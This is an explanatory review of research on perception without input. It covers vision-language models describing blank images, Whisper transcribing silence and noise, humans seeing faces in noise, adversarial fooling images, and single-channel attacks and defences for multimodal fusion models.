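Suppose someone asks a model how many dogs are in a picture. With a real photograph, the model might give "two" a probability of 60 per cent and a sentence saying the image is blank 0.1 per cent. A black image could raise the second figure to 5 per cent, but the model would still answer "two", so readers could not tell from the reply that anything had changed. In a small check, human annotators found that 20 of 25 responses in the visual sycophancy group gave a direct answer with no sign that the image was blank.

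Ahmed and colleagues trace the problem to training. A model usually learns to give the correct answer a high probability, and its loss is the penalty for giving that answer a low one. They compared the best possible model with the best model that ignores the images:

loss without images − loss with images = H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,V) = I(A;V|Q)

Here A is the answer, Q the question and V the image. H measures how uncertain the answer remains, and I is the information that the image adds once the question is known. If the images always settle a set of yes-or-no questions, they add 1 bit per question when "yes" is right half the time, but only 0.47 bits when "yes" is right 90 per cent of the time. The more predictable the answers are from the text, the less a model gains by using the images.

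The usual training data also contain no examples that pair a blank or mismatched image with a refusal to answer, so the training loss does not depend on how the model would respond to such an image. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model behaves as if it had filled in a likely picture for the question. Since people tend to collect medical images that show something noteworthy, this would explain why the invented diagnoses lean towards disease. The explanation is plausible, but they did not measure whether the model fills in a picture.

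*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) proposes that some mirages come from patterns in text alone, while others involve a false picture in the model's activations. If so, removing giveaway wording from the training data would help only with the first kind. The evidence is indirect, because the paper labels a response as a mirage when the model gives nearly the same one with and without the image, and a model that read the image correctly could also do that. The paper presents the two kinds as a hypothesis and does not test it by changing the activations.

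### Speech recognition over silence and noise

Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser, has a similar weakness. One part of the network, the encoder, converts the audio into numbers. Another part, the decoder, writes the transcript one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The probability of a transcript is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

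When audio contains no speech, it provides little information about which token should come next, so a speech recognition model's decoder relies on what usually follows in written text. To return an empty transcript, the decoder would have to choose the end-of-text marker immediately. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, argues that the decoder is worst at stopping because it was trained to write fluent text.

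The training data make this worse. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet without checking the transcripts by hand. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* that some silence or music may therefore be paired with unrelated text. The invented transcripts fit this explanation. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) found in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* that 35 per cent of them were "thank you" or "thanks for watching", which are both common endings for online videos.

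Other designs can invent text less often. Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025), in *Calm-Whisper*, ran Whisper large-v3 on UrbanSound8K, a collection of 8,732 short recordings of sounds such as jackhammers and air conditioners. It produced text for 99.97 per cent of them, while a recogniser called Conformer-CTC did so for 13.5 per cent. Conformer-CTC assigns each short slice of audio either a piece of text or a "blank" symbol, so producing nothing is a normal part of how it works. The two models also had different training data, which may account for some of the gap.

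Published hallucination rates for Whisper large-v3 vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. Whisper estimates the probability that a clip contains no speech, but by default it discards the transcript only if that probability is above 0.6 and its average confidence in the words is also low, so it can keep a fluent invented sentence. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) discarded every transcript with a no-speech probability above 0.6, regardless of the average confidence.

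| Study | Audio without speech | What counts as a failure | Rate for large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barański and colleagues | 301,317 files of sounds, noise and silence | Text with a letter or digit | 40.3% |
| Aparin and colleagues | 26,963 clips from three collections | Clip passes Whisper's default filter | 86.9% |
| Aparin and colleagues | UrbanSound8K | Clip passes Whisper's default filter | 96.0% |
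| Wang and colleagues | UrbanSound8K | Any output | 99.97% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | UrbanSound8K | Any text left after the stricter filter | 76.1% |
| Zolkepli | 1,168 clips of non-speech sounds | Words | 89.9% |
| Zolkepli | 42 clips of quiet room noise | Words | 61.9% |

The gap between 40.3 and 86.9 per cent probably reflects differences in the recordings as well as in the counting rules. Aparin and colleagues would count a lone full stop, which Barański and colleagues would not. Clip length strongly affects how often Whisper produces text. When Barański and colleagues cut or extended the same 200 recordings, Whisper produced text for 52 per cent of them at one second, 12 per cent at ten seconds and 62 per cent at thirty. Most of their main collection came from AudioSet, whose clips last ten seconds, while UrbanSound8K clips last up to four.

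Newer speech recognisers have the same problem. In *Whisper-Aware LLM*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several on 1,000 clips of noise chosen to be difficult. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2 per cent of the clips, and Fun-ASR for 29.3 per cent. The team's own model, which learns to estimate how unreliable the audio is and whose training included pure noise, produced text for 4.5 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable with Whisper's because the team did not report a rate for Whisper on the same clips.

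Ordinary recordings of speech also contain silence. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study, *Careless Whisper*, in which about 1 per cent of transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences. Such inventions were more common in transcripts of people with aphasia, a language disorder that can cause long pauses.

### Training vision-language models to decline

Ahmed and colleagues filled the gap in the training data. They first trained a model to match questions with the right images. They then showed it each question with the right image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind (such as another patient's X-ray), or a wrong image of a different kind. The model learned to answer when the image was right and decline otherwise.

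They applied the method to ten models, some of them more than once with different random starting points. The original models produced mirages for 45 to 88 per cent of the blank and wrong images. After training, the range was 3 to 18 per cent. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs, the results were:

| Image | Error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
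| Wrong, different kind | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, same kind | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right | Declines to answer | 2.6% | 14.8% |

However, the trained model also declines to answer more often when it has the right image. The rate ranged from 3.5 to 25.0 per cent across four runs that differed only in their random starting point. In one run of another model, InternVL3-8B, training cut mirages to 2.9 per cent, but the model declined to answer for 44 per cent of the right images and its accuracy fell from 52.9 to 35.9 per cent.

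The training has to include the kinds of image the model should reject. Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on only right and blank images stopped answering questions about blank images but produced mirages for 92 per cent of the wrong ones. Training it to refuse unanswerable questions about the right images left the overall mirage rate at 77 per cent. Instructing the original model to abstain when necessary lowered the mirage rate to 7 per cent, but the model then declined to answer for 38 per cent of the right images.

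Another form of training made the problem worse. Hong and Quan trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to prefer its response to the real photograph over its response to the black image. The share of black images for which it gave an answer rose from 45.8 to 99.7 per cent. They concluded that the model had memorised the preferred answers without learning to use the image.

### Quieting a speech recogniser

The simplest remedy for Whisper is to remove the silence first. Barański and colleagues added non-speech sounds before and after recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly. Its word error rate, which compares the number of wrong, missing and extra words with the number of words spoken, rose to 104.8 per cent. A separate program that detected speech and removed everything else cut the rate to 8.0 per cent. Deleting repeated text and phrases that Whisper often invents, using a list of those phrases,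 lowered it to 17.1 per cent alone and to 6.5 per cent when combined with the speech detector. However, the phrase list would also delete "thanks for watching" when a speaker really said it.

Other remedies change Whisper itself. The table shows their effects on large-v3, with the error rate measured on clearly read English audiobooks. The studies count failures differently, so changes within a row are more informative than differences between rows.

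| Remedy | Failures on non-speech audio | Word error rate on clear English |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining selected attention heads (Wang and colleagues) | 99.97% → 15.5% | 2.12% → 2.19% |
| Steering activations (Aparin and colleagues) | 86.9% → 27.3% | 2.11% → 3.70% |
| Removing directions from activations (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala) | 76.1% → 2.7% | 4.06% → 6.17% |
| Training on noise and spoken phrases (Zolkepli) | 99.9% → 47.8% | 3.5% → 4.1% |

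Each layer of Whisper's decoder has 20 attention heads, small parts of the network that control which earlier information affects the next token. Wang and colleagues switched off the same-numbered head in every layer, one number at a time, and found three numbers whose heads contributed most to the invented text. They then retrained only those heads on 105 hours of non-speech audio with empty transcripts. Retraining the whole decoder in the same way almost eliminated invented text, but raised the word error rate on real speech to 100 per cent.

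Steering changes a network's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Aparin and colleagues used a second network to break the encoder's activations into thousands of features, then adjusted the ten features most closely linked to invented text in each of two layers. This harmed transcription much more in Chinese, where the character error rate on one test rose from 9.3 to 59.9 per cent. This is probably partly because the second network had not been trained on Chinese speech.

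Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala compared the decoder's activations on noise clips that produced text with those on clips that did not, and removed the main directions in which the two groups differed. They applied the change only when Whisper already gave some probability to the clip containing no speech, but the system still rejected 2.9 per cent of the clear speech recordings as non-speech. Applying the change to every clip cut failures on UrbanSound8K to 0.9 per cent but made the system reject 10.5 per cent of the speech.

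Zolkepli found that training on non-speech audio can teach a model to output no text without teaching it to recognise speech. One version of Whisper, which a Malaysian group had trained partly on such audio, produced text for only 9.3 per cent of non-speech clips, compared with 80.7 per cent for the model it was built on. But when a synthetic voice spoke the phrases that Whisper often invents, the retrained version recovered 41 per cent of them, compared with 68 per cent for the original.

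Zolkepli therefore added 22,845 clips of these spoken phrases to a training set that already contained non-speech audio and ordinary speech. In 33 pairs of training runs with and without the extra clips, the clips reduced invented words in 31 pairs and helped the model recover more spoken phrases in 32. The version in the table recovered 82.7 per cent of the phrases, up from 69.8 per cent for the original large-v3, but its average character error rate across 58 languages rose from 30.5 to 39.8 per cent.

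## Do people also see and hear things in noise?

People report faces, letters and songs in pure noise, especially when told to expect them. In most of the experiments, they could also answer that nothing was there, and on average they did so more than half the time. How often they gave that answer depended partly on what they could see or hear and partly on what they expected. Signal detection theory measures these two influences separately.

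### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose an observer looks at a series of noisy pictures, some of which contain a face, and answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether each one does. The theory assumes that every picture gives the observer some amount of evidence for a face. Noise alone sometimes gives a lot of evidence by chance, and a faint face sometimes gives little, so the observer can't be certain from the evidence whether a face is present. The observer says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. A "yes" to a picture with a face is a hit, and a "yes" to noise alone is a false alarm.

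Sensitivity, written d′, is how far a real face raises the average evidence, in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is zero when the threshold lies halfway between the averages for noise and for faces, and negative when the observer says "yes" more readily. Researchers calculate both from the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Here is an observer whose sensitivity is always 1:

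| Observer's policy | c | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.5 | 50% | 16% |
| Neutral | 0 | 69% | 31% |
| Ready to say yes | −0.5 | 84% | 50% |

The observer sees equally well in all three rows. False alarms triple only because the observer demands less evidence.

Moving the criterion can be sensible. If a face is present with probability p, the observer gets the most answers right by setting

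c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

Expectation matters most when the evidence is poor. An observer with a sensitivity of 1 who believes that three quarters of the pictures contain a face should set c at −1.1, which produces false alarms on 73 per cent of the noise pictures. If the same observer believes that only a quarter contain a face, the false-alarm rate should be about 5 per cent. For an observer with a sensitivity of 3, the two rates are 13 and 3 per cent.

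Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026) tested this in *I see moving people* by showing 74 people short animations of moving dots. Twelve of the dots traced the joints of a walking person in half the animations and were scattered across the screen in the other half. Another 24 to 192 dots served as noise. The researchers told one group that 75 per cent of the animations contained a walker and the other group that 25 per cent did.

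The group expecting more walkers said "yes" more readily, and the difference between the groups was about twice as large in the heaviest noise as in the lightest. The largest difference was 0.53 on the scale of c. For the observer in the table, a gap of that size centred on the neutral setting would raise false alarms from about 22 to 41 per cent. But heavier noise also made both groups more inclined to say "no". The 26 people who guessed the purpose of the study before the halfway point showed almost no effect of expectation, presumably because they no longer believed the percentages.

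### Letters and faces

In *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, Gosselin and Schyns (2003) asked people to find the letter S in white noise, in which every pixel is random. None of the images contained an S, but the observers firmly believed they had seen one. In a second experiment, observers also firmly believed they had seen a smile on a face. The letter experiment took 20,000 trials per person, according to Roop, Parrell and Lammert (2023) in *A compressive sensing approach for inferring cognitive representations with reverse correlation*. They add that studies of this kind usually have fewer than five participants.

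With so many trials, researchers can check what people were responding to. A method called reverse correlation averages all the images that got a "yes" and subtracts the average of those that got a "no". The result looked like an S, because the observers had said "yes" more often when the random pixels happened to fall slightly in the shape of the letter. If they had answered without regard to the image, the result would have been a featureless grey.

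*Measuring internal representations from behavioral and brain data* (Smith, Gosselin and Schyns, 2012) used the method to study faces. According to *The Hidden Face Within*, by the science blogger Neuroskeptic, five people each judged over 10,000 random black-and-white grids after hearing that half of them hid a face. The subtracted images showed a fairly clear face for two people, a vaguer one for two others, and hardly any for the fifth.

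*Faces in the mist* (Rieth, Lee and colleagues, 2011) used far more people and fewer images. Its 699 students first practised finding real faces or letters in blotchy noise, and these became harder to find as the practice went on. They then judged 480 images of noise alone, each shown for at most 600 milliseconds. Liu and colleagues used a similar procedure in a brain scanner. National Geographic reports that 20 volunteers searched the images for faces and returned a week later to search the same images for letters. The rates below for Liu's study come from the Association for Psychological Science's *A Closer Look at the Face in Your Toast*.

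| Experiment | People | Target | "Yes" to pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | 5 | Face | 44% |
| Rieth and colleagues | 229 | Face | 32% |
| Rieth and colleagues | 211 | Letter | 36% |
| Rieth and colleagues | 259 | Face, with an oval drawn on every image | 36% |
| Liu and colleagues | 20 | Face | 34% |
| Liu and colleagues | 20 | Letter | 38% |

The volunteers in the scanner reported seeing faces in noise images one week and letters in the same images the next, so their reports must have depended on more than the images.

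### How much of this is seeing?

The instructions probably explain much of these rates. Rieth and colleagues told their students to report a target about half the time, and added that people who feel they are guessing can be quite accurate. A student who followed this instruction would have said "yes" to about half the noise images, so a rate of 32 per cent shows that the students resisted it somewhat.

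In *Anomalous visual experience is linked to perceptual uncertainty and visual imagery vividness*, Salge, Pollmann and Reeder (2020) repeated the face experiment with 42 people. They then changed the instruction for 37 others, telling them to say "yes" only if they thought they had really seen a face. The evidence that this reduced false reports of faces was weak. Changing the images had a much clearer effect. In a pilot experiment with three seconds of constantly changing noise, 88.5 per cent of the answers were "no face".

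People also differ widely in how often they see things in noise. Salge and colleagues cite an earlier study of 16 people whose rates ranged from nearly 8 to over 50 per cent. In their own first experiment, people who reported more vivid mental images tended to report more false faces, with a rank correlation of 0.32 (1 would be perfect). The correlation fell to 0.21 with the stricter instruction, so suggestibility may explain some of the link. *You Don't See What I See* links certain personality traits to both lower sensitivity to noisy images and more false alarms.

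Afterwards, most of Rieth and colleagues' students were convinced that some of the images had contained targets, and all five of Smith and colleagues' observers were shocked to learn that none had. But a person can be sure that some of 480 images contained faces and still have doubted each one. Reverse correlation doesn't establish that people saw faces either, because someone who saw no face but guessed by picking the most face-like blotches would also produce a face-like average. The averages also aren't always face-like. Rieth and colleagues found a pattern of eyes, nose and mouth only after they had added the oval, and Salge and colleagues found no significant pattern.

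How people search noise seems to affect what they see in it. In *Superstitious Perception*, Laflamme and Enns (2019) asked some people to search white noise actively for a target and others to let the target come to them. False alarms were related to how much the noise resembled the target only among the passive observers. The researchers also gave the task to a neural network, adjusting its threshold until it produced as many false alarms as people did, and it gave answers closer to those of the passive observers. Laflamme and Enns suggest that the active searchers relied on a remembered image of the target and ignored much of what was on the screen.

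### Hearing things, and seeing without input

Expectation also affects hearing. Neuroskeptic mentions the "White Christmas" test, in which people who expect to hear the song report music in pure white noise. People can also learn to expect a sound without being told to. If a faint tone accompanies a picture often enough, some people keep reporting the tone when only the picture appears, which psychologists call a conditioned hallucination.

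People can also perceive things that aren't there when a sense receives almost no input. People who look into a uniform field of light for several minutes sometimes begin to see patterns, and occasionally whole scenes. Some people who have lost much of their sight see detailed figures, faces or landscapes, a condition called Charles Bonnet syndrome. A common explanation is that the visual parts of the brain remain active even when they receive little input from the eyes. People with the syndrome usually know that what they see isn't real.

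### Can people read the pictures that fool machines?

The experiments so far used noise that nobody had designed to mislead. Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images allow a closer comparison with models. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) tested whether people can make sense of them.

They ran eight experiments online, each with roughly 160 to 370 people after exclusions. Most participants learned that a machine had given some pictures surprising labels, and had to guess which labels it had chosen. In the first experiment, they saw a patterned fooling image with two labels, the machine's own and one taken at random from the other images. The second experiment replaced the random label with the machine's second choice. The third showed all 48 labels and had two versions, one of which asked people what the picture was rather than what the machine had called it.

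In the fourth experiment, people saw eight pictures resembling television static and chose the one that best matched a label. The last three experiments used recognisable things that an attacker had visibly altered: handwritten digits, photographs with a noisy patch in one corner, and computer models of objects with a strange surface texture.

Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many people agreed with the machine more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, went back to the data and calculated how often people agreed:

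| Experiment | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Patterns, random alternative | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| 2. Patterns, machine's second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| 3a. Patterns, 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| 3b. Patterns, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| 4. Static, eight pictures | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| 5. Altered digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
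| 6. Photographs with a noisy patch | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 7. Altered 3D objects | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures are furthest apart in the third experiment. A person choosing at random among 48 labels for 48 images would match the machine once on average. Zhou and Firestone therefore counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the machine, along with half of those who had exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues worked out what this rule would give for people wearing blindfolds. The chance of k matches is

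P(k) = C(48, k) × (1/48)ᵏ × (47/48)⁴⁸⁻ᵏ

where C(48, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 48. This gives 37.2 per cent for exactly one match and 26.4 per cent for two or more, so the rule would count 26.4 + 18.6 = 45 per cent of blindfolded people as agreeing. The real figures of 88 and 90 per cent are well above that, so the agreement was genuine, but it was small. None of the 335 people in the two versions agreed with the machine on even half of the images.

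A few images accounted for most of the agreement between people and the machine. One of them, which the machine labelled "chainlink fence", looked like a chainlink fence. For about three quarters of the images, the label people chose most often differed from the machine's. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using colour and rough shape to rule out labels, which works well when the other labels are random.

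### Five further experiments

To test this, they asked 200 people to choose one of four labels for each of ten patterned images. One image, which the network labelled a volcano, contains a glowing orange curve. Half the participants chose between "volcano" and three random labels. The other half chose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which could go with an orange glow. Participants agreed with the network 49.8 per cent of the time with random labels and 28.5 per cent with the competing ones. Guessing would give 25 per cent.

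The choice of image mattered just as much. Nguyen and colleagues had made five fooling images for each of these categories, and a separate group of 100 people picked the one that looked most like the category and the one that looked least like it. New participants, given random alternative labels, agreed with the network far more often than chance on the most similar images and less often than chance on the least similar, although the network was equally confident about both.

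In the third experiment, people chose among ten labels. They agreed with the machine on about 26 per cent of the images made to fool ImageNet networks, but were close to the chance rate of 10 per cent on those made to fool a digit classifier. They were at chance on static that the digit classifier accepted as numbers. For the fourth experiment, the team used gradient methods to make new static to fool two ImageNet networks. People picked which of three pictures contained a given object. They were at chance overall, and did not do significantly better on any single picture.

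This last result seems to contradict Zhou and Firestone's fourth experiment, in which people matched static to labels at more than twice the chance rate. But Zhou and Firestone used different pictures, which came from an evolutionary search, and they noticed that many had a small object-like shape near the middle. Their participants also saw all eight pictures on every trial and improved over the trials. Zhou and Firestone interpreted the improvement as learning, though people may also have been eliminating pictures they had already used.

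The fifth experiment used 20 images that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. People again agreed with the networks well above chance when the alternatives were random, but slightly below chance when the alternatives were competing labels. Two networks agreed on a label over 90 per cent of the time, whereas a network and a person agreed about 10 per cent.

The tests with competing labels somewhat favour disagreement between people and the network. The researchers chose competing labels that suited the picture, and in the fifth experiment they based these on what other people had said it looked like. Someone who saw every feature of the volcano image might still have no reason to prefer "volcano" to "table lamp". But Dujmović and colleagues wanted to show this difference between people and the network, which was over 99 per cent confident in "volcano" with all 1,000 labels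 available.

Zhou and Firestone found that people can see some of the features that lead a network to its label, and later experiments with random alternatives confirmed this. Their stronger claim, that people and machines generally agree, has not held up. Dujmović and colleagues go further and conclude that the two categorise objects in fundamentally different ways. The patterned images do not quite support that conclusion, because people noticed the same orange curve but did not treat it as decisive. The gradient-made static supports it better, since people found nothing in it that they could use. These findings concern image classifiers from 2020 or earlier, most of them trained on ImageNet.

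### Reporting that nothing is there

Zhou and Firestone doubt that their participants truly recognised most of the images. They point out that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. A classifier can only express either judgement by giving "dog" the highest score. The participants were similarly restricted, because none of the eight experiments let them answer that the picture showed nothing.

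People in the noise experiments could answer that nothing was there. In the last face experiment by Salge and colleagues described here, 30 people watched changing noise for several minutes at a time and pressed a key only when they thought they saw a face. Faint real faces appeared occasionally. Five of the 30 people never reported a face that wasn't there.

Some models can do this too. Qwen3-VL-32B almost always did so with black pictures, but Pixtral-12B rarely did. Whisper often invents text even though it could return an empty transcript. The models' error rates are not directly comparable with the 32 to 44 per cent for people, because the people were looking for one kind of target and had been falsely told that it would often be present. Such false information also affects models. For example, a line announcing an attachment made chat apps more likely to describe a missing picture.

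Laflamme and Enns came closest to a direct comparison, because their network and their human observers judged the same kind of noise and could both answer "no". But the researchers set the network's threshold to match the human false alarm rate, which determined how often it answered "no" to pure noise.

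## What happens to a model when one of several input channels is wrong?

Suppose three sensors measure the distance to the same wall and read 20, 21 and 400 metres. The mean of the readings is 147 metres, and the median is 21. The third sensor shifts the mean in proportion to its error, but the median is just the middle reading, so it would still be 21 if the third sensor read 4,000.

The median works here because all three sensors measure the same quantity and only one is faulty. If two sensors read 400, the median would also be 400. With only two sensors, reading 20 and 400, the disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which sensor to believe. A camera, a microphone and a written description don't produce numbers in the same unit, so a neural network has to learn how to combine them, a step called fusion. A common method joins the features from every channel into one long list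 and computes weighted sums of them.

### Why fusion tends to average

Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, analysed the simplest case, a linear model with two sources. They assumed that the right answer y depends on three pieces of information. Only the first source carries z₁, only the second carries z₂, and both carry z₃. For example, a camera records colour, a lidar records depth, and both can register that an object is there. With β₁, β₂ and β₃ as the importance of each piece, the right answer and the model's answer are

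y = β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + β₃z₃

ŷ = (β₁z₁ + g₁z₃) + (β₂z₂ + g₂z₃)

The first bracket comes from the first source and the second bracket from the second. On clean data the model is exactly right whenever g₁ + g₂ = β₃, so clean data can't determine how to divide the shared weight between the sources. The standard least-squares solution, which has the smallest weights that fit the data, gives each source half. If only the shared information matters, the model then averages the two sources. With three sensors, the same calculation gives each a third of the weight, and the answer is 147 metres.

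An equal split is not always the safest one. Let β₁, β₂ and β₃ be 1, 3 and 4, and add random noise with a variance of 1 to one source at a time. The expected squared error is β₁² + g₁² when the noise is in the first source and β₂² + g₂² when it is in the second:

| Division of the shared weight | Error, noise in source 1 | Error, noise in source 2 | Error, noise in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ = 2, g₂ = 2 | 5 | 13 | 18 |
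| g₁ = 3, g₂ = 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The equal split is better when both sources are noisy, so training with noise in both at once favours it, but the split leaves the model more vulnerable to a fault in the second source. Kim and Ghosh therefore minimise the larger of the two single-source errors. To apply this to a deep network, they alternate clean and noisy examples. For each noisy example, one version of their method adds noise to each source in turn and updates the network using the worst result. This made a camera-and-lidar object detector more robust to noise in one source without reducing its performance on clean data.

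Even with better-balanced weights, a linear model lacks a median's resistance to outliers. As long as the weights are fixed, a large enough fault in one source can move the model's output by any amount. To ignore a faulty source, a model needs weights that change with the input. Deep networks can learn such weights, but doing so does little to improve their performance on clean training data.

### Attacking one channel

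Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, measured how much damage a single channel can do in the worst case. For channel i, their attack looks for the perturbation

δ⁽ⁱ⁾ = arg max L(f(xᵢ + δ, x₋ᵢ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here f is the model, xᵢ is the attacked channel, x₋ᵢ represents the other channels, which stay unchanged, and y is the right answer. The loss L grows as the model's answer gets worse, and ε limits the size of the perturbation. The search takes ten steps, each in the direction that raises the loss. For text, the attack replaces one word per sentence.

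The team tried this on three tasks, each with three channels:

- In EPIC-Kitchens, a model names the action in a video clip filmed from the wearer's viewpoint, using picture frames, motion and sound. An answer consists of one of 126 verbs and one of 331 nouns.
- In KITTI, a model finds cars, pedestrians and cyclists from a camera picture, a lidar depth map and a second depth map estimated from a pair of camera views.
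- In CMU-MOSI, a model judges whether a segment of a filmed movie review is positive or negative from the video, the sound and the words.

A standard model that combined the features of all three channels identified 30.2 per cent of kitchen actions correctly on clean data. Attacking any one channel reduced this to 0.0 per cent. The perturbed channel outweighed the two clean ones, even though they still contained useful information. Models trained on only those two channels scored between 21.9 and 25.6 per cent.

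Averaging the outputs of three separate networks, one per channel, did not help. One extreme score can outweigh the other two, just as one extreme distance can outweigh the others in an average of distances. Suppose two networks score "cut" 2 points above "wash", and the attacked network scores "wash" 10 points above "cut". The average score for "wash" is then 2 points higher, although two of the three networks scored "cut" higher.

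These attacks are more precisely targeted than an ordinary sensor fault, and the attacker knew everything about the model. But Yang and colleagues report that attacks also succeeded when the attacker didn't know how the model combined its channels or what the other channels contained. The experiments may even understate one practical risk, because two of the three KITTI channels come from cameras and a real camera fault could affect both.

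### Finding the odd one out

The team's defence compares the channels before combining them:

1. Each channel passes through its own feature extractor, which the team trained on clean data and then left unchanged.
2. A small "odd-one-out" network compares the three sets of features. It outputs four probabilities, one for each channel being inconsistent with the others and one for all three being consistent.
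3. Four small fusion networks combine the features. Three of them each leave out a different channel, and the fourth uses everything.
4. The model adds up the four results, weighting each by the matching probability. If the camera is probably the odd one out, the result that leaves out the camera counts most.

During training, the team attacked each channel of every example in turn, computing each attack against the current version of the defended model. The odd-one-out network learned to identify the attacked channel, and the fusion networks learned to give the right answer.

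If the fusion networks simply averaged the readings from the three distance sensors, the four results would be 210.5 metres without the first sensor, 210 without the second, 20.5 without the third and 147 with all of them. If the odd-one-out network assigned a 97 per cent probability to the third sensor being wrong and 1 per cent to each of the other three possibilities, the final answer would be 25.6 metres. That is far better than 147, but the 3 per cent assigned to the other possibilities still adds about five metres.

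The table compares the methods under attack. The first row for each task gives the scores on clean data. Scores are accuracy for actions and sentiment, and average precision for cars, which reflects both missed cars and false detections. The last column is for a model that never uses the attacked channel.

| Task and attacked channel | Standard fusion | Odd-one-out fusion | Attacked channel left out |
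|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions, no attack | 30.2 | 31.4 | – |
| Pictures | 0.0 | 16.8 | 21.9 |
| Motion | 0.0 | 22.1 | 23.8 |
| Sound | 0.0 | 22.1 | 25.6 |
| Cars, no attack | 93.5 | 90.6 | – |
| Camera | 14.3 | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| Lidar depth | 1.6 | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Stereo depth | 3.6 | 89.8 | 92.8 |
| Sentiment, no attack | 79.8 | 82.0 | – |
| Sound | 56.9 | 73.2 | 78.6 |
| Video | 51.2 | 69.9 | 73.4 |
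| Text | 39.5 | 66.1 | 69.8 |

The defence also beat two earlier methods that the team had retrained on attacked data. The margin was 7.8 to 25.2 points on the kitchen videos, 19.7 to 48.2 on driving scenes and about 2.6 to 6.7 on sentiment. Training the defence takes fairly little compute when the feature extractors are large. On KITTI, for example, the team trained only about 3 per cent of the model's parameters on attacked data.

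The method works best when the channels duplicate one another. On KITTI, where all three show the same scene, the odd-one-out network identified the attacked channel in 93.5 to 98.2 per cent of cases. On the kitchen videos the range was 73.4 to 88.6 per cent, and the network correctly classified only 66.8 per cent of clean clips as clean. Channels in these videos often differ without any fault, because a knife can move silently and a tap can run out of view.

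It also relies on most channels being right. If an attacker perturbs two channels so that they agree, the clean channel becomes the odd one out. Yang and colleagues left attacks on several channels for later work.

### Replacing whole channels

*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) introduces OMD-Bench, a test for models that take video, audio and text together. The conflicts between channels are obvious, unlike the tiny changes made in an attack, which people may not notice. The test uses 27 "anchors", which are things people can recognise through any of the three channels, such as a barking dog, thunder or someone playing a guitar.

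At first, all three channels present the same anchor. The team then replaces some of them with clear material about other anchors, so the video might show a dog while the text describes thunder. Each channel can be kept or replaced, which gives 2³ = 8 patterns. The team applies all eight to two versions of each of 255 questions, one with real recordings and one with AI-generated video and audio, for a total of 4,080 test items.

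Each question requires the model to recognise the anchor and know a fact about it, such as how many strings a guitar has. There are five options. One is right, three are the right answers for other anchors, and the fifth is to abstain. The table gives the mean accuracy of ten models on the AI-generated version, when they answered without first writing out their reasoning:

| Channels replaced | Channels still right | Mean accuracy |
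|---|---|---|
| None | All three | 90.0% |
| Audio | Video, text | 89.3% |
| Video | Audio, text | 83.9% |
| Text | Video, audio | 70.5% |
| Video, audio | Text | 79.6% |
| Audio, text | Video | 68.7% |
| Video, text | Audio | 36.4% |
| All three | None | 52.6% |

Replacing one channel lowered scores by about 9 points on average, but by 19.5 points for text, 6.1 for video and only 0.7 for audio. The models did better with correct text and two wrong channels (79.6 per cent) than with wrong text and two correct channels (70.5 per cent), so they were not taking a majority vote.

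Annotators recognised the anchor about equally well from video, text or audio alone, in 93 to 95 per cent of cases. But the text descriptions are whole passages of prose, and Al Nazi and colleagues acknowledge that the models may rely on text partly because those passages contain so much information. One of the ten models, GPT-4o-mini, also received the audio as a written description because it could not process sound directly.

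A model that often abstains can get a low Shapley value for audio, one of the paper's measures, even if the sound never misleads it. The value is the average change in accuracy when a channel is right rather than replaced, taken over every combination of the other channels. Audio appears harmful by this measure because its value was negative in seven of the ten models, mainly because they did worse with only the audio right than with nothing right. But with only the audio right, the models usually had to answer the question, while with nothing right they nearly always had to abstain. Frequent abstention therefore lowers accuracy in the first condition and raises it in the second. Gemini 2.0, which abstained most, had the lowest value for audio, and VideoLLaMA2, which abstained least, had the highest.

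### Declining to answer when the channels disagree

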